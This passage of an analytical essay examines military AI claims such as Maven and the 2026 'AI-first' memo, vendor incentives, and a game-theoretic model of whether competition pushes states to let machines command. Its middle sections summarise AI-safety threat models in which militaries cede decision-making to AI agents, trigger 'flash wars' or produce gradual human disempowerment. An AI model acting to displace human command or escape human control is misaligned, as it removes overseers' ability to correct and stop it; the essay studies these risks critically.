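The armed services compete for budgets, and the 2026 defense budget included a separate line for AI and autonomy for the first time, at $13.4 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) relays a report that about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A corps that can show this has a strong case for more software. The services also have reason to resist, because money for drones and software could otherwise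 go to the ships, aircraft and brigades around which officers build careers.

Research institutes and advisory bodies also have a stake in these claims. DARPA sponsored the CSBA study of its own mosaic concept, but the funding did not lead to the strongest claim for automation, because the study leaves command to people. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, is a more troubling case. He chaired a national commission on AI whose 2021 report urged "ubiquitous AI capabilities and new warfighting paradigms", and also held investments in military technology companies, including Rebellion Defense.

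### The "AI-first" strategy of January 2026

Political leaders gain credit more than money. In a memorandum of January 9, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth orders the US military to become an "AI-first" force and credits the American lead in military AI to President Trump's first term (Department of War, 2026). Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes his slogan, "Speed wins; speed dominates." He announced the strategy at SpaceX, which sells to the Pentagon. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, read the strategy as a change in who holds authority to decide.

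The speed Hegseth calls for in the memorandum is mostly speed of adoption. He wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and monthly reports on how fast seven leading projects deploy. One of them, Agent Network, would develop AI agents for "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution". That could lead to automated command, but the memorandum doesn't say that machines should replace commanders. Hegseth also writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He offers no evidence for this judgment, which is about buying and fielding software rather than about combat.

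Two of his orders could make claims about speed harder to check. The first makes future funding depend mainly on how much people use the AI systems and how the systems affect the mission. Usage is normally modest evidence that a tool is good, because busy officers abandon bad ones, but it is much weaker evidence once a superior has ordered them to use it. The second has the Pentagon's cost office review the funding of exercises that "do not meaningfully incorporate AI". An exercise that tests only how well a human staff copes without AI could therefore lose funding, though one that compares staffs with and without it should pass.

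Hegseth also wants to remove "blockers" to several things, including test and evaluation. The wording leaves open whether he wants faster testing or less of it. A new board can waive requirements that aren't in law, but Courtney points out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that Congress wrote binding rules into the 2026 defense act.

### Promises and measurements

Claims about one stage of the work have held up best, as with the gains in planning that the Air Force reported from DASH-3.

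Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who headed the agency then in charge of Maven, said at a Palantir conference that Maven can produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. US forces struck about 340 targets a day in Iran, so one hour's recommendations would have lasted them almost three days. The claim may be true, but it is weak evidence of the war's pace.

Going from 2,000 people to 20 would be a hundredfold gain, but the two groups worked more than 15 years apart, and sensors and networks improved in that time as well as targeting software. The comparison is also of output alone, without the number of targets that were mistakes. At a Palantir event in March 2026, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, demonstrated Maven and said that "it literally took hours to do what you just saw". A demonstration shows how fast the software runs on a case the presenter chose, but a wartime staff also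 has to deal with missing and contradictory reports.

Even user counts can be hard to reconcile. Tom's Hardware reports more than 20,000 active Maven users in 2026, four times as many as in March 2024. That implies about 5,000 users then, but Sankar spoke of tens of thousands that same year. He may have testified later in the year or counted everyone with an account, so the gap doesn't prove that he exaggerated.

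Some inflated figures come from the press rather than vendors. A Tom's Hardware headline said that investment in Maven had grown to $13 billion, but the $13.4 billion in the article is the whole AI and autonomy budget line, including $9.4 billion for aerial drones and $1.2 billion for supporting software.

Luckey's promise is the hardest to test. The war with Iran was not swift and had not been won by December, but he could answer that the United States fought it mostly with the older platforms he wants to replace.

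### Company staff inside headquarters

King calls the new partnership between armed forces and technology companies a "military-tech complex". The phrase adapts President Eisenhower's 1961 warning about a "military-industrial complex" of armed forces and arms makers. Targeting software needs constant upkeep, so the company's engineers come to work in the headquarters, whereas a tank manufacturer can leave once it has delivered the tank.

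An engineer who sits beside the targeting officers learns in an afternoon what a written requirement might take a year to convey. But that engineer may also be the best person to judge whether the software works, and the engineer's employer profits if the answer is yes. If the staff forgets how to do the job another way, the headquarters can't easily change suppliers. Hegseth's memorandum is meant to prevent this by requiring designs that other companies can connect to without the main contractor's help. The no-bid work for Palantir seems to have the opposite effect.

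Technology executives also move into government. In her 2026 essay, Schwarz notes that four executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI became senior officers in the Army Reserve without any specific military training. They may give excellent advice, but their industry sells technology for faster warfare and would gain if they told the Army that war was speeding up.

### An older belief in efficiency

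Profit can't be the whole explanation, because the belief is older than the companies. *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, traces it to the 1920s, when supporters of air power hoped to defeat a country by systematically bombing its industry. Computers provided new tools for pursuing the idea in Vietnam. Westmoreland was predicting almost instant targeting in 1969, decades before venture capitalists took an interest in the subject.

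Barrett-Taylor and Wilde distinguish efficiency, which saves time and labor, from efficacy, which achieves the aim of the war. Precision weapons made up 8 percent of American munitions in the 1991 Gulf War and 68 percent in Iraq in 2003, yet the second war went on for years after the invasion. The paper also suggests that targeting is a source of power within the military. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the US Army sent teams to study local culture, but commanders arguably set their work aside as remote surveillance and targeting took over, and knowledge that couldn't be turned into data lost influence, as did the people who had it.

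This account explains why officers with nothing to sell might sincerely believe in speed, but it does less to show that they are wrong. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde ask why data-driven targeting has not made Russia's defenses collapse, but Ukraine might have done worse without such targeting.

### The skeptics' own interests

If 20 people with software can replace 2,000, then 1,980 posts are at risk. Many of the officers in those posts are the ones armies ask whether software can replace a staff. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde quote the political scientist James Scott on how experts and their institutions struggle to control what counts as knowledge. They apply this to the supporters of targeting, but it applies just as well to a colonel who insists that war is an art. The large established contractors also gain if the Pentagon doubts that drones and software will decide the next war. And scholars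 who have built careers on criticizing military technology would find it awkward to say that it works.

Some people with no obvious interest in promoting the claim also make it. IntelliNews' *Europe's defence tech push risks outpacing strategy, Carnegie warns* reports that Raluca Csernatoni, a Carnegie researcher who wants Europe to slow down, warns against "sleepwalking" toward a military capable of "machine-speed war". She treats such a war as a real danger, though warnings of larger dangers also attract more attention.

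A motive to exaggerate makes a statement less informative, which is different from making it false. Let P be the probability that a claim is true before anyone speaks, a the chance that a vendor would make the claim if it were true, and b the chance that the vendor would make it if it were false. Then

probability after hearing the claim = P × a / (P × a + (1 − P) × b)

Suppose P is 30 percent, and the vendor would certainly make the claim if it were true but would also make it 80 percent of the time if it were false. Hearing the claim then raises P only to about 35 percent. Someone who dismissed the claim because of its source would be wrongly assuming that hearing it lowers P. Passing an independent test that 90 percent of sound products and 10 percent of unsound ones would pass raises P from 30 to 79 percent. The same formula applies to an officer who would defend human command whether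 or not it was still necessary.

### Evidence that would settle a claim

In a useful test, the organizers would publish beforehand when the clock starts and stops, and they would count the time people spend correcting the software's mistakes. Both staffs would get the same sensors and reports. The umpires would hide decoys and protected buildings among the targets so that they could count errors as well as output. The organizers would be paid the same whatever the result, and they would publish the failures.

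To test the forcing argument, the umpires would need three groups: a staff without the software, a staff that uses it and approves each strike, and the software acting without approval. Suppose they hit 20, 45 and 48 of 100 mobile targets, with similar numbers of mistakes. The vendor could truthfully say the software more than doubled the hits, but removing the human decision would have added only three. If the results were 20, 25 and 48, waiting for approval would have prevented 23 of the 28 additional hits, and supporters of automated command would have much of the evidence they now lack.

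## Whether competition forces militaries to hand over command

A government may think that human commanders can run a dispersed force well and still automate command because it fears that a rival will. According to step 5 of the forcing argument, there will be such a rival. How much pressure this creates depends on how much a side gains from letting a machine command and how much harm the machine's mistakes do. It also depends on each government's beliefs about both, which may be wrong.

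### The military argument

The opinion article on cyber defense in The Cipher Brief calls human review "both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage", because an enemy may be willing to do without it. Its author is much more cautious about lethal decisions, but questions what human review achieves. Reviewers who redo the machine's work give up most of the time it saved, while those who don't may add little protection. But review could also be partial. An officer could check only the targets close to a school or a hospital, which would take far less time than redoing the whole list.

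Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that governments may fear losing a conventional war so quickly that they would have no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might then plan to launch as soon as they detect an attack, or authorize subordinates in advance to launch. NTI's *Risky Business*, which reports his views, adds that the same fear could lead nuclear-armed states to automate a first strike. Only the automated first strike is clearly automated command, since the other two options can leave the decision with people. Horowitz expects governments to take fewer such risks if they are confident that enough of their nuclear weapons would survive an attack.

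Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, connects speed with coordination. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he imagines a soccer game with 100 players on each side and 50 balls. People would have to organize it completely differently, whereas robots might coordinate perfectly. He also describes a possible tipping point where combat becomes too fast for people to respond, so they have to leave the decision loop altogether. But he believes the shift will take decades, according to Rodriguez's summary of the interview.

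### The same argument in AI safety

Hendrycks (2023), who studies the dangers of advanced AI, makes a more general version of the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He points out that natural selection can happen outside biology wherever there is variation, some resemblance between one generation and the next, and traits that spread at different rates. Armies could meet these conditions if they tried different command systems and copied the ones that won. Hendrycks predicts that competition among "corporations and militaries will give rise to AI agents that automate human roles". People would check the machines carefully at first, then stop after months or years without finding anything to correct. Countries that resisted automation would lose out to those that didn't.

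*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) describes a feedback loop in which AI speeds up war, people find it harder to keep up, and militaries respond by using more AI, until they "must cede decision-making power to advanced AIs". In the paper's example, leaders might accept a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if the alternative were a 99 percent chance of losing a war. If every side reasons this way, nobody gains much of an advantage and everyone is in more danger. But the example depends heavily on the 99 percent figure, which is hypothetical.

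Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect countries that rely on people for defense to fall behind "those states willing to give more power to AI systems". They also warn that an automated force would weaken a domestic check on rulers, even if it never malfunctioned. Soldiers can refuse an order, or stand aside while others overthrow a government, so a ruler can't mistreat them too badly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies the argument about competition directly to armed forces and predicts that military leaders will "inevitably conclude" that machines should replace human operators.

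The claim that competition will inevitably force militaries to hand over command seems too strong. Competition can eliminate weak companies quickly because customers choose between companies every day and the losers go bankrupt. But major powers seldom fight each other, and a defeated army often survives and blames something other than its command system. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) also criticizes the gradual-disempowerment scenarios for assuming that technical progress will continue without interruption. Competition could still be strong enough to matter, but these arguments don't establish how much a military would gain by automating command.

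### A game between two militaries

A simple game with invented numbers shows why the size of the gain matters. Two equally strong militaries each choose between a human commander with good planning software and delegation, which here means letting a machine command. Winning is worth 100 and losing is worth nothing. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. A side that delegates alone raises its chance by g and lowers its rival's by the same amount. Delegation also has an expected accident cost of 10, over and above the cost of mistakes that human commanders would make. So

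value of delegating alone = 100 × (0.5 + g) − 10

| Choice | Value if g = 0.30 | Value if g = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep human command | 50 each | 50 each |
| One side delegates | 70 for that side, 20 for its rival | 45 for that side, 45 for its rival |
| Both delegate | 40 each | 40 each |

When g is 0.30, a side that delegates alone gains 20 and its rival loses 30, which leaves the rival with 20. The rival can raise that to 40 by delegating too. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by delegating no matter what the other does, but both end up 10 worse off than if neither had delegated.

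When g is 0.05, delegating alone loses 5. A side whose rival has delegated gets 45 by keeping human command and 40 by copying the rival. Human command is therefore better in both cases, and the rival's automation creates no reason to follow. The dividing line is

g = accident cost / value of winning = 10 / 100 = 0.10

The game leaves out the danger that two automated systems could set each other off, which *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* calls a "flash war". Suppose this danger raised each side's accident cost to 35 when both delegate. Each would then get 15, while a side that kept its human commander against an automated rival would get 20. Competition would no longer force both sides to delegate, even with g at 0.30. But each would want to be the only side with a machine in command and might hurry to delegate first.

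With the original accident cost, both sides would gain from a treaty if g were 0.30. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that each country might insist that its adversaries keep human control. In the game, such a treaty would save each side 10, but a side that secretly broke it would gain 20. Inspectors would have trouble catching the cheater, because a single software setting could determine whether a system needs approval to act.

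### How the skeptical arguments change the gain

The value of g depends on what the machine replaces. An army that already has planning software can't count that software's speed as a benefit of removing the commander. In the first result of the hypothetical test at the end of the previous section, only the last three of the software's 48 hits would count toward g.

Most of the skeptical arguments reduce the expected advantage of automating command. If crews need 18 hours to load, fly and check the damage, a machine that decides instantly won't shorten that work. If captains can already make decisions in parallel, removing the general saves less time. Jamming keeps a central machine's orders from reaching its units, and it may also increase the harm from accidents by preventing anyone from stopping a mistaken attack.

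The arguments give little reason to lower the estimate of g in close-in missile defense and some cyber defense, where deciding can take up most of the available time. Suppose g, the value of machine command, is 0.30 in urgent defense and zero elsewhere, and urgent defense determines a sixth of the outcome of a war. Then g for the whole war is 0.30 / 6 = 0.05. Delegating everything gains 5 and loses 10 to accidents. But if losses from accidents shrink in proportion, delegating only urgent defense gains the same 5 and loses about 1.7, for a net gain of 3.3.

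A war with many more missile attacks would change these figures. If urgent defense determined half of the outcome, g would be 0.15, and delegating everything would beat delegating nothing by 5. Delegating only the urgent half would be better still, with a net gain of 10. A military under competitive pressure might therefore automate a good deal without having any reason to automate its campaign planning. This weighs against treating missile defense as the first step toward a machine general.

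### What happens if a government is wrong about the gain

The main limit on the skeptical conclusion is that governments act on what they believe g to be. A side that believes g is 0.30 will delegate even if g is actually 0.05, expecting to gain 20 but losing 5. If its rival makes the same mistake, both lose 10. Their results may not reveal the error, because each side still wins half the time, as it would if delegation had been essential for keeping up.

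Nor does a government have to be confident that speed is so valuable. Suppose it gives a probability q to the higher value and 1 − q to the lower one. Then

expected g = 0.05 + 0.25q

This exceeds the dividing line of 0.10 when q is more than 20 percent. With these invented numbers, a defense minister who thought the skeptics were 75 percent likely to be right could still have reason to automate command. Skeptics therefore need evidence strong enough to remove most of the doubt, and the history in the earlier sections probably can't do that for a force that doesn't exist yet.

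Scharre has long worried about related mistaken beliefs. In 2019 he argued that "the perception of a race" was a greater danger to each country than falling behind, because it would lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems (CNAS, 2019). *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) denies that there was an AI arms race, but warns that military competition could still speed up war and reduce human control. James Johnson, who made the case against automating orientation, writes in an article for CSIS that several scholars expect the perceived benefits of moving first to create a self-fulfilling spiral.

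Horowitz gives a reason to think the mistake will be temporary. He describes an early "hype period" in which people overestimate a technology. A "trust gap" may follow, in which they underestimate it, and experience should then make their estimates more accurate. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals distrusted breech-loading and repeating rifles that already worked, and probably hurt their army's performance by adopting them late. A military could likewise underestimate automated command. If g were really 0.30 and only the rival realized it, the side that kept human command would get 20 when it could have had 40.

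He also points out that "militaries want their systems to work", and that difficulty in validating AI has slowed its adoption by the US armed forces. This is more reassuring for a system that crews can test every week than for software meant to command a war against a major power, which has the testing problem that Parnas described. Vendors and officials with an interest in promoting speed would have the most influence where good tests are missing.

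A government might also automate command for reasons unrelated to winning, even if its dispersed forces didn't need it. Suppose that g is 0.05 and that replacing a large staff with software saves money worth 6 on the same scale. Delegating alone now yields 5 + 6 − 10 = 1, so it looks worthwhile even though the military effect is a loss of 5. A service might also favor automation if it received more money for an automated headquarters than for a human one. The officials who approved the change would get credit for the savings immediately, but the mistakes might not harm soldiers until years later.

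### Why delegation could spread

Even a military that sensibly automates only missile defense might not stop there. The Cipher Brief article argues that weapons have been crossing the supposed line for decades. Soldiers on the ground had to mark targets for laser-guided bombs, while crews using GPS-guided weapons only had to enter coordinates. People still chose the targets, so this is a history of autonomy in weapons rather than command, but it shows how each new step can look small.

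INSS's *Losing the Loop* describes one way the habit could spread to command. When a system chooses and acts within a set mission, people defer to it because it seems reliable. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people over-rely more often on an aid that is always highly accurate than on one whose accuracy varies. An officer who has watched a missile-defense system succeed many times may therefore misjudge whether it should also move the batteries.

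An experiment by Kahn and colleagues is more encouraging. In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets tried to identify a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. Compared with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were similar in age and education, the cadets showed less automation bias and had better-calibrated trust in the algorithm. That suggests training can help. But the survey took most cadets about 12 minutes and nobody was in danger, whereas Johnson cites research showing that people defer more to machines under stress and time pressure. The experiment also tested only how well people use advice, so it can't show whether superiors will later decide to stop asking for their approval.

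Kahn and colleagues also dispute a well-known example of humans gradually losing control. They think early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to check Lavender's targets were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of the system reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. If so, the short check described earlier is weaker evidence that a machine had taken over, though the commanders would still be responsible for setting those levels.

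Wars may not correct a mistaken belief quickly enough. Suppose one side delegates alone and thinks the two values of g are equally likely. Its chance of winning is 80 percent if g is 0.30 and 55 percent if g is 0.05. After one victory, the probability that g is 0.30 should rise from 50 to only 59 percent:

0.80 / (0.80 + 0.55) ≈ 0.59

It would take six victories in a row to reach 90 percent. No major power is likely to fight six comparable wars with the same command system, and its generals may take the first victory as proof. Smaller actions provide more evidence, since a missile-defense crew might see the results of hundreds of interceptions. A military can therefore learn more about the narrow tasks that skeptics already concede to automation than about command of a whole campaign.

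### What better AI would do to the accident cost

Better AI could make delegation attractive by reducing losses from accidents, even if speed became no more valuable. If the loss from accidents fell from 10 to 4, the dividing line for g would fall to 0.04. With g at 0.05, a side that delegated alone would then gain 1. Both sides would therefore delegate, and each would be 4 worse off than if both had kept human command.

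People make deadly mistakes too, and the accident cost counts only the additional harm from machines. Kahn and colleagues write that in 1988 the combat system on the *Vincennes* correctly identified the Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. If machines made fewer serious mistakes than commanders, the accident cost would be negative, and both sides would be better off delegating even if g were zero. This is Lacey's argument from machine superiority, and it would hold even for a country with no rival.

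Horowitz expects accidents to become less likely if AI improves very quickly, because the systems will be more reliable. They may also be less likely if it improves very slowly, because militaries won't consider the systems ready. The risk is greatest in between, when a system is exciting enough to deploy but still has serious safety problems. Hegseth's order to put new commercial models into use within 30 days makes such a deployment more likely, at least for software that nobody has had time to test in a headquarters.

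### What governments were doing in 2025 and 2026

The main US rule is the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise an appropriate level of human judgment over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve every strike. Because the directive concerns weapons, it is an imperfect guide to software that assigns units or sets priorities. US policy is stricter for nuclear weapons. Horowitz quotes a 2022 commitment to keep a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

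Since January 2026, Hegseth's "AI-first" strategy has pushed for faster adoption of AI, but not for replacing commanders. Congress has directed the Pentagon to develop standard ways to assess AI models, according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point. The essay argues that commanders will not use an autonomous system with confidence unless they can limit what it may attack. That is sensible, but better assurance would reduce the expected harm from accidents, making delegation both safer and more attractive.

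About 60 countries have endorsed a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which calls for training to reduce automation bias. A UN expert group on autonomous weapons included a similar measure in a provisional text dated May 2025. Such training might prevent accidents, but it wouldn't stop a government from deciding to remove the human commander.

Kahn and colleagues report that the United States, China and Russia are all experimenting with AI decision support in their command structures. Ukraine uses systems such as Delta and Kropyva to combine battlefield data and make recommendations. These programs fit the skeptics' expectation that militaries can automate much of their staff work first. But they also fit Horowitz's trust gap, in which militaries delay a change that would help them.

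### Party control and automated command in China

China, the United States, Britain and France have all said that they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control such weapons. These commitments do not cover conventional war, where a mosaic force would mostly fight.

The Chinese Communist Party's control of the army could make China either more or less likely to automate command. Political officers share authority with unit commanders, and the party insists that the army answer to it. A machine that set its own priorities would weaken that arrangement, and the party would have to trust the engineers who built it. But Horowitz argues that autocratic governments often distrust their soldiers, and that robots would let a few loyal people operate large forces from central command posts. He thinks Leninist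 governments such as China's may be especially inclined to centralize.

Horowitz's scenario still has people in command. The loyal operators at the central post would choose the aims, and machines would replace the soldiers and junior officers who might disobey. That would be automated control, so a party determined to keep its authority could want extensive automation and still reject automated command. Horowitz also reasons from the type of government, so his argument doesn't show what Chinese commanders plan to do.

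In the basic game, a side should delegate command if g is above 0.10 and keep human command if g is below it, whatever its rival does. The exception is when a flash war makes mutual delegation much more dangerous. Otherwise, neither side needs to guess the other's plans, though American planners may be tempted to assume the worst about China, and Chinese planners who read about an "AI-first" US military may do the same. The Pentagon would learn more about whether to automate command by testing a machine against its own commanders than by trying to discover China's intentions.
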